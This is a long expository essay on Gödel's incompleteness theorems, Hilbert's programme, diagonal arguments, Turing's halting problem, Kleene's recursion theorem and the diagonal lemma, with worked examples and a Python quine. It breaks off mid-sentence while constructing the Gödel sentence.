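# Diagonalisation, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and the Limits of Self-Verifying Systems

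## Formal theories, programs and the coding that links them

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems about formal theories, which are sets of axioms and inference rules precise enough for a program to check any proof. The first theorem is that a consistent formal theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence of its own language neither proved nor refuted. The second is that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved a similar result about programs, which implies that no program can determine in every case whether another program will ever stop. All of these proofs use the diagonal argument.

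A self-verifying system proves, by its own rules, that those rules do not lead it into error. The results limit what such a system can do. "Error" may mean a contradiction or a false conclusion, and the difference matters a good deal.

### Hilbert's programme

The theorems answered questions that David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the day, had been pressing since 1900. In a Paris address that year, as Glasman recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026), Hilbert proposed an "axiom of solvability", which held that every mathematical question can be answered in a finite number of purely logical steps. He was responding to the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, who had told German scientists in 1872 that some things would never be known (*ignorabimus*, "we shall not know"). Hilbert replied that there is no *ignorabimus* in mathematics. He also wanted a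 proof that the axioms of a theory never lead to contradictory results.

Consistency soon became urgent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell published a paradox showing that naive set theory was inconsistent, and by the 1920s a group of critics around the Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer was rejecting much of the ordinary reasoning about infinite collections. From 1921 on, Hilbert responded with a two-step plan, which Zach (2026) sets out in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*. The first step was to turn mathematical statements into formulas of an artificial language, and proofs into derivations from a small set of axioms. The second was to show, without appealing to the infinite, that no derivation ends in a contradiction.

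Hilbert called the permitted means "finitary". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, finitary reasoning deals with signs that a person can survey completely, such as rows of strokes, with operations such as joining two rows, and with properties that a calculation settles, such as being prime. A formal proof is also a finite row of signs, so the claim that a theory is consistent is a claim about signs, namely that no sequence of formulas is a derivation of a contradiction. The plan's attraction was that someone who distrusted infinite sets could accept a finitary proof of this claim and would then have no reason to fear contradictions from the rest of mathematics.

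Hilbert expected completeness and decidability as well as consistency. Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* traces the search for a general decision method to the same "no *ignorabimus*" conviction. It describes how completeness and decidability became closely linked in the 1920s, while Hilbert's collaborators in Göttingen worked on special cases of the decision problem. The general problem, known as the *Entscheidungsproblem*, asked for a method that determines, for any given statement of first-order logic, whether logic alone proves it. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there is".

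At a congress in Bologna in 1928, Hilbert announced that two colleagues, one of them John von Neumann, had already proved the consistency of number theory, and that the proof for analysis lacked only an elementary lemma. In September 1930, a day after Gödel announced the first incompleteness theorem in Königsberg, Hilbert gave a speech in the same city that included his best-known line, "We must know. We shall know." Von Neumann then found a counterexample to the method behind Hilbert's Bologna claim.

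### Formal theories

A formal theory T has a language, a set of axioms and rules of inference, and a program must be able to recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. A *proof* in T is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last formula is a *theorem* of T. Gödel began *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* by observing that large parts of mathematics had already been formalised in this way, so that proofs in them need only a few mechanical rules.

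The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a sign 0 for zero and a sign S for "the successor of", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2, together with +, ×, = and the logical signs. These are its axioms, for all numbers x and y:

- ¬(0 = Sx)
- Sx = Sy → x = y
- x + 0 = x
- x + Sy = S(x + y)
- x × 0 = 0
- x × Sy = x + (x × y)
- induction: [A(0) ∧ ∀x(A(x) → A(Sx))] → ∀x A(x)

The last line stands for infinitely many axioms, one for each formula A of the language. This causes no problem, because a program can check whether a given formula has that shape.

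Here is a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The fourth axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0). The third gives S0 + 0 = S0. Replacing S0 + 0 with S0 in the first equation gives S0 + S0 = SS0. A checker could confirm each step without knowing what any of the signs mean.

T is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction such as 0 = 1. In standard logic a contradiction lets T prove every sentence, so an inconsistent theory is useless. T is *sound* if it proves only true sentences, which for PA means sentences true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. T is *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, where refuting a sentence means proving its negation.

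A sound theory proves only true formulas, so it cannot prove 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. Hilbert's school used this argument for the easiest case, the part of arithmetic without "for all" or "there is". Its formulas are statements about particular sums and products, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". Anyone who can add, multiply and read a truth table can work out whether such a formula is true. Every axiom is true and the one rule of inference preserves truth, so no derivation can end in ¬(0 = 0). Zach gives this argument in full, and all of it is finitary. It fails once "for all" is added, because nobody can check every number. For the full theory, Hilbert planned to convert any derivation of a simple numerical formula into one that stays inside the quantifier-free part. A supposed proof of ¬(0 = 0) would then become a quantifier-free proof of it, which cannot exist. The hard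 part was to show by finitary means that the conversion always finishes.

A consistent theory can still be unsound, and Goodstein's theorem provides an example. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The values can grow enormously, yet Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence always reaches 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. If PA is consistent, adding the negation of Goodstein's theorem to it therefore gives a theory that is consistent but unsound.

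Consistency is a much weaker condition than truth, because a consistent theory can have a false axiom. One example is PA with the added false axiom "some Goodstein sequence never reaches 0". If this theory were inconsistent, PA alone would prove by contradiction that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and PA does not prove that. For each particular starting number, the enlarged theory proves that the sequence reaches 0, because a long enough calculation is a proof. It also proves that some starting number is an exception. The theory cannot derive a contradiction from these results, because a proof is finite and cannot go through infinitely many cases one by one.

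Some theories are complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later showed the same for the elementary theory of the real numbers and for elementary Euclidean geometry. These results suggest that Hilbert's hopes were not foolish. Incompleteness arises when a theory can handle both addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

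### Programs

Gödel's conditions on a formal theory rely on the idea of a mechanical check, but in 1931 logicians had no agreed definition of "mechanical". Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by analysing how a person calculates with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with a symbol. At each step it scans one square. A fixed table determines, from the present condition and the scanned symbol, what to write or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which condition comes next. The American logician Alonzo Church had reached an equivalent definition in a different way. Logicians now generally accept that these definitions capture everything a person could compute by rote, a view called the Church–Turing thesis. From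 here on, a *program* is anything such a machine can run, or equivalently anything a modern programming language can express, with no limit on memory or time.

A machine's table is a finite piece of text, and Turing turned that text into digits. For example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever gets the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Since a program is now a number, it can be the input to another program. Turing used this to describe a *universal program*, which takes the description of any machine and writes out that machine's successive states, looking up the rules at each step, and so produces the same output. Every ordinary computer works on this principle, running whatever program someone loads into it.

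A question that takes an input, such as "is n prime?", is *decidable* if some program always answers it correctly after finitely many steps. It is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms every yes but may run for ever on a no. For example, a program can look for integer solutions to an equation such as x² + y² = 2 by trying all the pairs in turn, and here it soon finds x = 1, y = 1. On x² + y² = 3 the same program would search for ever, and the search would never show that no solution exists. "Does this program halt?" is also semi-decidable, because we can run the program and answer yes if it stops.

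If both a question and its opposite are semi-decidable, the question is decidable. We can decide it by alternating single steps of the two programs, since one of them must eventually return yes.

Theoremhood fits this pattern. A program can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a proof in T, and print the last line of each one that is. Every theorem of T eventually appears on the list. We can therefore confirm that a sentence is a theorem by waiting for it to appear, but if it is not a theorem, the wait never ends. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for being a proof with a test for being a theorem. Every formal theory has a test for proofs by definition, but theories with a fair amount of arithmetic usually have no test for theorems.

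If a program can list the theorems of a complete theory T, then a program can also decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. It searches the list until the sentence or its negation appears. Completeness guarantees that one of them will, and if T is consistent, only one will. If T is inconsistent, every sentence is a theorem and the test is trivial. Hilbert's hopes for completeness and for a decision method were therefore hard to separate, because within any one theory the first would have provided the second.

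### Formulas as numbers

PA is about numbers, and its own formulas and proofs are strings of symbols. To make PA bear on its own proofs, Gödel gave every string a number, now called its *Gödel number*. The following codes belong to a slightly simplified version by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, which Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* explains:

| ¬ | ∨ | → | ∃ | = | 0 | S | ( | ) | , | + | × |
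|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Take the formula 0 = 0. Its symbols have the codes 6, 5 and 6. Raise the first three primes to those powers and multiply:

2^6 × 3^5 × 5^6 = 64 × 243 × 15,625 = 243,000,000.

Decoding starts by dividing the number by 2 as many times as possible, which is six, leaving 3,796,875. Dividing that by 3 five times leaves 15,625, which is 5⁶. The exponents 6, 5, 6 encode the formula 0 = 0. Because whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, no other formula can have this number.

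A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way, with the numbers of its formulas as exponents. If 0 = 0 is the first line of a proof, the proof's number begins with the factor 2^243,000,000, which already has about 73 million digits. Nobody has to calculate with such numbers, because the coding only requires a mechanical way to translate proofs into numbers and back.

Facts about symbols now become facts about numbers. The formula ¬(0 = 0) has the number N = 2^1 × 3^8 × 5^6 × 7^5 × 11^6 × 13^9. That it begins with "¬" amounts to this: N is divisible by 2 and not by 4. The language of PA can express that directly, as

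∃x(x × SS0 = N) ∧ ¬∃x(x × SSSS0 = N),

with N written out as a very long row of S's before a 0.

Proof checking can be coded in the same way. "This line is an axiom" and "this line follows from those two" become calculations with exponents. PA has no symbol for powers, but Gödel showed how to encode a list of numbers of any length as two numbers and recover each entry as the remainder of a division. Addition and multiplication are then enough to express all these calculations. This gives an arithmetical formula, Prf(x, y), which is true exactly when x is the Gödel number of a proof of the formula with number y. For any two given numbers, PA proves the corresponding instance of Prf(x, y) if the relation holds and refutes it if not.

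The *provability predicate* ∃x Prf(x, y) means "the formula with number y has a proof". If a proof exists, PA can prove that it does by using the proof's number as x, but if no proof exists, PA may be unable to prove that. Semi-decidable problems have the same asymmetry, since a program can confirm every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no".

### Questions that people run together

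The question "Is every truth provable?" needs to specify a theory, because any true sentence is provable in a theory that includes it as an axiom. Gödel's first theorem shows that no single consistent formal theory proves every truth of arithmetic. Glasman concludes that the theorem showed Hilbert's axiom of solvability to be false. That is right if a solution has to be a derivation in a theory fixed in advance, but the theorem does not settle whether mathematicians could answer every question by finding new axioms as they go.

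Whether a general procedure exists is a question about an infinite family of yes-or-no questions. Any single one is trivially answered correctly by either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no", even if nobody can say which. The word "undecidable" is used both for a family with no such procedure and for a sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes. A theory can have a procedure for deciding its theorems without being complete. For example, a program can decide the theorems of first-order logic with equality but no other predicate, function or constant symbols, and no axioms about how many things exist, yet this theory neither proves nor refutes "there are at least two things". Turing and Church showed in 1936 that the *Entscheidungsproblem* has no solution.

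The coding turns "T is consistent" into an arithmetical sentence, Con(T): no number is the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in T. A proof of Con(T) in T would by itself be poor evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent T would prove every sentence, including Con(T). Hilbert wanted a proof by weaker and safer, "finitary" methods. But if T cannot prove Con(T), neither can any weaker methods contained in T. Zach relates that von Neumann and Hilbert's assistant Paul Bernays saw at once how damaging Gödel's second theorem was, because they believed that the theories in question already contained all finitary reasoning. The theorem still allows a consistency proof that uses methods from outside T. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for PA in 1936, using a form of induction that PA itself cannot prove.

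## The diagonal argument and the halting problem

The diagonal argument takes a table and builds a row that the table does not contain. Here is a small case, with four rows of four digits:

| | place 1 | place 2 | place 3 | place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| row 2 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 0 |
| row 3 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| row 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is 1000. Swapping 0s and 1s gives 0111. This string differs from row 1 in the first digit, from row 2 in the second, from row 3 in the third and from row 4 in the fourth, so it is not a row of the table. Any table of four rows must omit at least twelve of the sixteen possible four-digit strings, but the method also works when the rows and digits go on for ever, because it uses only one digit from each row.

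### Cantor's theorem and Russell's paradox

In 1891 the German mathematician Georg Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, applied the method to infinite sequences of two symbols. Given any list E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on of such sequences, he constructed a new sequence E₀ whose first symbol differs from the first symbol of E₁, whose second differs from the second of E₂, and so on. If E₀ were on the list, say as E₁₇, its seventeenth symbol would have to differ from itself. Adding E₀ at the top does not complete the list, because the longer list has a new diagonal, which yields another missing sequence.

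Programs do fit on a list, because each one is a finite text and finite texts can be listed in order of length. So there are sequences of 0s and 1s that no program prints. This argument only compares the sizes of the two collections and does not produce an example, but Turing later produced one.

Yanofsky points out in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that the new row only has to differ from each existing row in at least one place, so it does not have to come from the diagonal. In the small table, flipping row 1 at place 2, row 2 at place 1, row 3 at place 4 and row 4 at place 3 gives 1100, which is also missing. The diagonal is the easiest choice, and it has a special meaning when the rows and columns stand for the same things.

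Russell's paradox follows from a diagonal argument. In a table with a row and a column for every set, an entry is 1 if the column's set is a member of the row's set and 0 if it is not. The diagonal then records which sets are members of themselves. Swapping the 0s and 1s on the diagonal gives the row that would belong to R, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. By Cantor's argument, this row is not in the table, so R does not exist. Naive set theory, however, assumes that every condition determines a set, including the condition "is not a member of itself". R must therefore be in the table, and it is then a member of itself if and only if it is not.

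According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, this is close to how Russell found the contradiction in 1901. Cantor had proved that there is no largest set, because every set has more subsets than members. Russell believed there was a set of everything, which would have to be the largest, and applied Cantor's proof to it. In June 1902 he wrote to the German logician Gottlob Frege, whose axioms implied the naive principle. Frege's second volume on the foundations of arithmetic was already in press.

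The contradiction does not depend on any facts about sets. For any relation, nothing bears it to exactly those things that do not bear it to themselves. That is why no village can have a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. People easily accept that there is no such village, but giving up R was harder because it meant giving up the principle that produced it. Standard set theory now lets a condition select members only from an existing set.

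### The general theorem

In 1969 the American mathematician F. William Lawvere proved a theorem that covers all these cases. He stated it in category theory, an abstract theory of functions and how they combine, but Yanofsky's version uses only sets.

Let T be a set of labels and Y a set of values. A *table* is a function f from T × T to Y, where f(x, t) is the entry at place x of row t. Row t *represents* a function g from T to Y if g(x) = f(x, t) for every x in T. A *fixed point* of a function α from Y to Y is a value y such that α(y) = y.

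**Theorem.** If some table f represents every function from T to Y, then every function α from Y to Y has a fixed point.

*Proof.* Take any α and define g(x) = α(f(x, x)), which is the diagonal with α applied to each entry. By assumption some row t represents g, so f(x, t) = α(f(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = t gives f(t, t) = α(f(t, t)), so f(t, t) is a fixed point of α.

To prove an impossibility, let Y be {0, 1} and let α swap the two values. This α has no fixed point, so no table of 0s and 1s represents every function. If T is the set of whole numbers, this is Cantor's result about sequences. Lawvere (2006) remarks in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of the original paper, that the famous diagonal argument is just the contrapositive of the theorem.

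The theorem also has a positive use, since it guarantees fixed points wherever a complete table exists. This is of little use for ordinary sets. Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, shows that a table can represent every function from T to Y only if Y has exactly one element, because with two or more there is always some α that moves every value. The guarantee is more interesting when we consider only functions of a certain kind. The proof only needs a row for g, so it still works if the table represents all functions of that kind and g is one of them.

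Higuchi gives an example in which the labels and the values are both sets of whole numbers. The permitted functions follow rules of the form "once the input contains these finitely many numbers, put n in the output". Every rule has a code number, so a set of rules is also a set of whole numbers and can label a row. For instance, the set {14, 98} contains the rules "always output 4" and "output 7 once the input contains 1 and 2". Given {1, 3} it returns {4}, and given {1, 2, 5} it returns {4, 7}. This table represents every permitted function. The flip "output n if n is not in the input" is not permitted, because adding n to the input would remove n from the output, and no set of rules can do that. So there is no contradiction, and every set of rules has an input that it returns unchanged, such as {4} for {14, 98}.

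### Turing's argument

The machines in Turing's 1936 paper print 0s and 1s and are meant to go on for ever. Turing called a machine *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits and *circular* if it prints only finitely many. The name "circular" is a little misleading, because a circular machine need not repeat itself. For example, a machine that prints a digit for every even prime it finds will print one digit, for 2, and then search larger and larger numbers without finding another.

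The computable sequences are those that circle-free machines print. They can be listed, since each comes from a machine and every machine has a number. Flipping the diagonal of this list gives a sequence that differs from every sequence on it, so the flipped diagonal is not computable. Turing identified the assumption that it is computable as the mistake in a diagonal argument that the computable sequences cannot be listed. To compute the flipped diagonal, a machine would have to go through all machine numbers and skip the circular machines, because otherwise it would eventually wait forever for a digit that never comes. Every other step is mechanical, so no machine can test whether other machines are circle-free.

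*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) reports the philosopher Peter Millican's suggestion about where the idea came from. A footnote in Turing's paper refers to two pages of a textbook that discuss Richard's paradox. The paradox starts with a list of all the English phrases that define a real number. Flipping the diagonal digits of the numbers they define produces a new number that none of the phrases defines, yet the description of this construction is an English phrase that defines it. Millican thinks that Turing replaced "definable in English" with "computable", which has an exact meaning, and saw that the contradiction then disappears if there is no test for circle-freeness.

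Turing worried that this short proof might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", so he gave another that leaves the diagonal unflipped. Suppose there is a test for circle-freeness, and a machine H applies it to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. When H finds the nth circle-free machine, it works out that machine's nth digit and prints it. Each stage ends after finitely many steps and there are infinitely many circle-free machines, so H is circle-free too. Eventually H reaches its own number, and the test must return "circle-free". If H is the nth such machine, it has to work out its own nth digit, but its only instruction for doing so is to work out that same digit. H therefore never prints the digit and is circular, which is a contradiction, so the test cannot exist.

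Turing then used this result to prove that no machine can test whether a given machine M ever prints a 0. Suppose there were such a test. Let M₁ be a copy of M that prints another mark instead of its first 0, let M₂ do the same with its first two 0s, and so on. Let G be a machine that applies the test to M, M₁, M₂ and so on in turn, and prints a 0 if and only if it finds one that prints no 0s. Then G prints a 0 exactly when M prints only finitely many 0s, so applying the test to G shows whether M prints infinitely many. The same method works for 1s, and together the two answers show whether M is circle-free, which no machine can test.

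This argument works only if the printing test is a program, because G has to contain it. Hamkins and Nenu explain that deciding circle-freeness is strictly harder than deciding halting or printing. Even a machine that was always given correct answers about halting could not decide circle-freeness in every case.

Turing used the printing result to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem*. He showed how to write, for any machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable if and only if the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would also decide which machines ever print a 0, so no such method exists.

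### The modern proof

The word "halt" does not appear in Turing's paper. Hamkins and Nenu found the familiar proof in a 1952 book by the logician Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the printing problem is almost the same. One can change a machine to stop when it prints a 0, or to print a special mark just before it stops, so a test for either event gives a test for the other.

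Turing evidently knew a direct proof as well. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) recalled in a letter to a journal that Turing had explained one to him in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he had promptly forgotten the details. He reconstructed it in a few lines of code. In its usual form the proof supposes that there is a program `halts(p, x)` that always finishes, returning true if program p halts on input x and false if it does not. Then this is also a program:

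```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

- **The table** has a row for every program and a column for every program text used as an input. The entry is 1 if the row's program halts on the column's text, and 0 if it does not.
- **The diagonal** records whether each program halts when its input is its own text.
- **The flip** is `contrary`, which halts on p exactly if p does not halt on p.

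Since `contrary` is a program, it has a row, and one entry in that row is for the text of `contrary` itself. If `contrary` halts on its own text, then `halts` returned false, which means `contrary` does not halt. If `contrary` does not halt on its own text, then `halts` returned false, which makes `contrary` halt. Both cases are contradictory, so `halts` does not exist.

The construction also produces a specific failure for any program offered as a halting test. The program replaces `halts` and is then applied to `contrary`, with `contrary`'s own text as input. If it returns true, `contrary` loops, and if it returns false, `contrary` stops, so either answer is wrong. The only other possibility is that the test never finishes.

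The proof is short enough for a computer to check. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) describe how their theorem-proving program checked it for programs written in a simple form of Lisp. Boyer and Moore supplied some of the definitions and intermediate lemmas.

### Why programs that run for ever escape the contradiction

At first sight the diagonal argument seems to rule out Turing's universal program too. Let U(x, t) be the output of program t on input x. The universal program computes this table, and every function that a program computes has a row in it. Now flip the diagonal:

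```
flip(x):
    y = U(x, x)
    if y = 0: return 1
    else: return 0
```

This is a valid program, so it has a row, yet the diagonal argument seems to show that it cannot have one. The contradiction disappears because `flip` never returns a value when it runs on its own text. Its first step is to compute U(flip, flip), which means running `flip` on its own text again, and that run begins with the same step, and so on without end. The table therefore has a blank at this place, and there is no value that differs from itself. In terms of the general theorem, Y has gained a third possibility, "no output", which the flip leaves unchanged.

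Filling every blank with a 0 gives a well-defined table, but no program computes its flipped diagonal. The blog post *more on the diagonal* (2013) uses this to give another proof that halting is undecidable. With a halting test, a program could complete the table by checking whether each computation halts, then running it if it does and writing a 0 if it doesn't. The program could then compute the flipped diagonal, which is impossible.

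If we instead keep only the programs that always halt, their table has no blanks, but no program can compute the whole table. Higuchi proves that no always-halting program computes a table whose rows include every yes-or-no function that an always-halting program can compute. Therefore, if every program in a programming language halts, and an always-halting interpreter can run them all, the language must omit some of these functions.

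This difference played a part in the acceptance of the Church–Turing thesis. When Church proposed it, Kleene, then his student, tried to refute it. He planned to flip the diagonal of the functions covered by Church's definition, which would give a computable function outside the class. He soon realised that no mechanical procedure could carry out the flip, and later recalled becoming a supporter of the thesis overnight.

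### Programs that use their own code

Because the table of programs is complete, the general theorem gives reason to expect fixed points, and Kleene found them in 1938. Let f be any always-halting program that takes the text of a program and returns the text of a program. It might rename variables, delete every third line or replace the whole text with something else. By Kleene's *recursion theorem*, there is a program e such that, on every input, e and f(e) either both run for ever or both halt with the same output.

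Higuchi's proof builds e in three steps.

1. For any program x, let q(x) be the text of the following program: "On input z, run x with its own text as input. If the result is a program v, run v on z." Producing this text always takes finitely many steps, even when running it would take for ever.
2. Let b be a program that, on input x, returns f(q(x)).
3. Let e be q(b).

On input z, e first runs b on b's own text. By the second step, the result is f(q(b)), which is f(e). Then e runs f(e) on z, so e and f(e) behave alike. Running x with its own text as input is the diagonal, and f takes the place of the flip.

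The program's behaviour stays fixed, though its text may change. If f adds 1 to a program's number, it changes every number, but the theorem still guarantees two consecutive numbers whose programs do the same thing. So no mechanical edit changes the behaviour of every program.

Yanofsky derives the recursion theorem from the general theorem, but his derivation seems to assume too much. It treats f as an operation on functions, which only makes sense if f turns programs with the same behaviour into programs with the same behaviour. Adding 1 to a program's number does not do this in general. *The gate of self-address* (2026) states that Lawvere's theorem requires an operation that depends on behaviour alone, while Kleene's theorem also covers operations that depend on the program's text. The two proofs share the diagonal step, but neither theorem is simply a case of the other.

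For programmers, the main consequence is that any program can obtain and use its own code. Let `task(code, z)` be a program, and let f(e) be the text of a program that runs `task(e, z)` on input z. A fixed point of f is a program that runs `task` with its own text as the first input. It can measure its own length, send a copy of itself or simulate itself. It could also run a supposed halting test on itself and then do the opposite of the predicted behaviour, which is how Strachey's version of the halting proof works.

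The simplest example is a program that prints its own text. Here is one in Python, of the kind that Higuchi describes:

```python
s='s=%r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template in which `%r` is a gap for quoted text, `\n` is a line break and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The first line of the output is `s=` followed by the template in quotation marks, and the second is `print(s%s)`. The program therefore prints its own two lines without opening the file that contains them.

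A program can print its own text without containing a complete copy of itself, which would need to contain another copy, and so on. It uses one string twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as material to insert. Gödel used the same device, in what logicians now call the diagonal lemma, to obtain an arithmetical sentence equivalent to a statement about its own code number. The recursion theorem gives a short proof of Rice's theorem, which extends undecidability from halting to nearly every question about what programs compute.

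### What undecidability leaves open

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Each program still either halts or does not halt on a given input, and the result does not identify any particular program whose behaviour nobody could ever discover.

Many cases are easy, including some in which the program never halts. If a program returns to an earlier state, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction, it will repeat itself for ever, and another program can detect the repetition. Hamkins and Nenu observe that all the difficulty lies with programs that run for ever without repeating a state.

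A real computer has finite memory, so it must eventually halt or repeat a state, which makes its halting problem decidable in principle. If everything that determines the next step fits into n bits, there are at most 2ⁿ states, and a computer that is still running after 2ⁿ steps will never stop. This rarely helps in practice, because 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

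A mathematical proof can show that a program never halts even when no amount of running would show it. Consider a program that goes through all positive whole numbers a, b, c and all exponents n greater than 2, and halts if it finds a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. With unlimited memory it never repeats a state, because the numbers keep growing. We know it never halts because Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

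Turing noted that one can often show that whole classes of machines are circle-free, even without a general test. No machine can print the infinite sequence of correct answers to the question "is machine number n circle-free?" As far as anyone knew, Turing wrote, it might be possible to work out as many of these answers as one liked, but not by a uniform process. After enough of them, finding more would require "an essentially new method".

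## Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

A program can print its own text by using one string twice, as instructions and as data. Gödel did the same with formulas. For any suitable theory T, his construction produces an arithmetical sentence G, and T proves that G is equivalent to "T does not prove G".

The table behind it has a row for every formula with one free variable and a column for every number. The entry for the formula A(x) and the number n is the sentence A(n). Since each formula also has a Gödel number, the diagonal contains the sentences in which a formula is applied to its own number. A function called diag locates them. If m is the Gödel number of a formula A(x), then diag(m) is the Gödel number of the sentence A(m), and for any other m, diag(m) is just m. (Inside a formula, a letter such as m stands for the numeral, a row of m S's before a 0.)

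For example, let e be the number of the formula ∃y(x = y + y), which means "x is even". Then diag(e) is the number of the sentence ∃y(e = y + y), which means "e is even". This sentence is true because the coding by powers of primes gives every formula an even number.

A program can compute diag by decoding m, substituting the numeral and encoding the result. Gödel's proof also requires diag to be representable in T.

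### Representing a calculation in a theory

A formula D(x, y) *represents* a function f in T if, whenever f(m) = n, T proves

∀y(D(m, y) ↔ y = n).

So for each input, T proves that n is the output and that nothing else is. Similarly, a formula represents a relation if T proves every instance where the relation holds and refutes every instance where it does not. Smith (2011), in *The First Incompleteness Theorem*, calls this "capturing", as a reminder that T proves the facts case by case. *Defining* a relation only requires the formula to be true of the right numbers. Whether a formula defines a relation depends on what the language means, while whether it represents one also depends on what the axioms can prove.

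The theorem needs only very weak axioms. *Robinson arithmetic*, or Q, has the axioms of PA without induction, plus the axiom that every number except 0 is a successor. Q cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x, although it proves each instance, such as 0 + 1 = 1. Yet Q represents every function that an always-halting program computes, and so does every theory that contains Q.

The main obstacle is that a calculation has many steps, while the language has only addition and multiplication. For example, the relation 2ˣ = y holds if there is a list of numbers that starts with 1, doubles at every step and has y at place x, counting from 0. To express this, Gödel coded lists as pairs of numbers, with β(c, d, i) defined as the remainder when c is divided by d(i + 1) + 1. With c = 67 and d = 2, the divisors for i = 0, 1 and 2 are 3, 5 and 7, and the remainders are 1, 2 and 4. The pair 67 and 2 therefore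 encodes the list 1, 2, 4, and every finite list has such a pair. The relation 2ˣ = y then becomes "there are c and d such that β(c, d, 0) = 1, each later entry up to place x is twice the one before, and β(c, d, x) = y".

The same method works for any program, with a list of its successive states in place of the powers of 2. Q can prove that 2² = 4 by checking the remainders for 67 and 2, and if the formula is chosen carefully, Q also proves that no other value is possible.

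Conversely, if a consistent theory represents a property of numbers, a program can decide whether a number has that property by searching the theorems until the relevant instance or its negation appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every consistent formal theory that contains Q, however strong, therefore represents the same properties, namely the decidable ones.

### The diagonal lemma

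**Lemma.** Let T be a formal theory that contains Q. For every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G, with Gödel number g, such that T proves G ↔ F(g).

*Proof.* Let Diag(x, y) be a formula that represents diag in T.

1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y(Diag(x, y) ∧ F(y)). In words, applying formula number x to its own number gives a sentence whose number has the property F.
2. Let k be the Gödel number of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(k), which is ∃y(Diag(k, y) ∧ F(y)).
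3. G is the result of applying B(x) to its own number, so diag(k) = g.
4. Since Diag represents diag, T proves ∀y(Diag(k, y) ↔ y = g).
5. T can therefore replace Diag(k, y) in G with y = g, which proves G ↔ ∃y(y = g ∧ F(y)).
6. The right-hand side is equivalent to F(g), so T proves G ↔ F(g).

G is called a *fixed point* of F. It contains the numeral for k and a description of how to get from k to G's own number, g. It does not contain the numeral for g, which in the usual codings would be too long to fit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* notes.

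Most fixed points do not show that T is incomplete. For example, if F(x) is "x is odd", then G is equivalent to "g is odd". Every formula has an even number under the prime coding, so G is false and T refutes it.

Many logicians find the proof easy to check but hard to understand. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, quotes one who knew nobody with a fully satisfying understanding of why the lemma works. Grelling's paradox helps a little. An adjective is "heterological" if it does not describe itself. For example, "long" is heterological because it is a short word. Then "heterological" is heterological if and only if it is not. If F(x) is "sentence number x is not true", then B(x) means that formula number x is not true of its own number. B is the formal counterpart of "heterological", and G applies B to B's own number. Yanofsky derives the lemma from the general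 fixed-point theorem, with formulas as the rows.

In 1931, Gödel constructed only the sentence he needed. Textbooks often credit the general diagonal lemma to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who published a version in 1934. According to Smith in *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, Carnap proved the slightly different result that G is true if and only if F(g) is true. The lemma states that T *proves* the equivalence, and Gödel's main argument depends on that provability.

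### The Gödel sentence

Now let F be "not provable in T", or ¬∃x Prf(x, y), where Prf represents the proof relation of T. By the lemma there is a sentence G such that T proves

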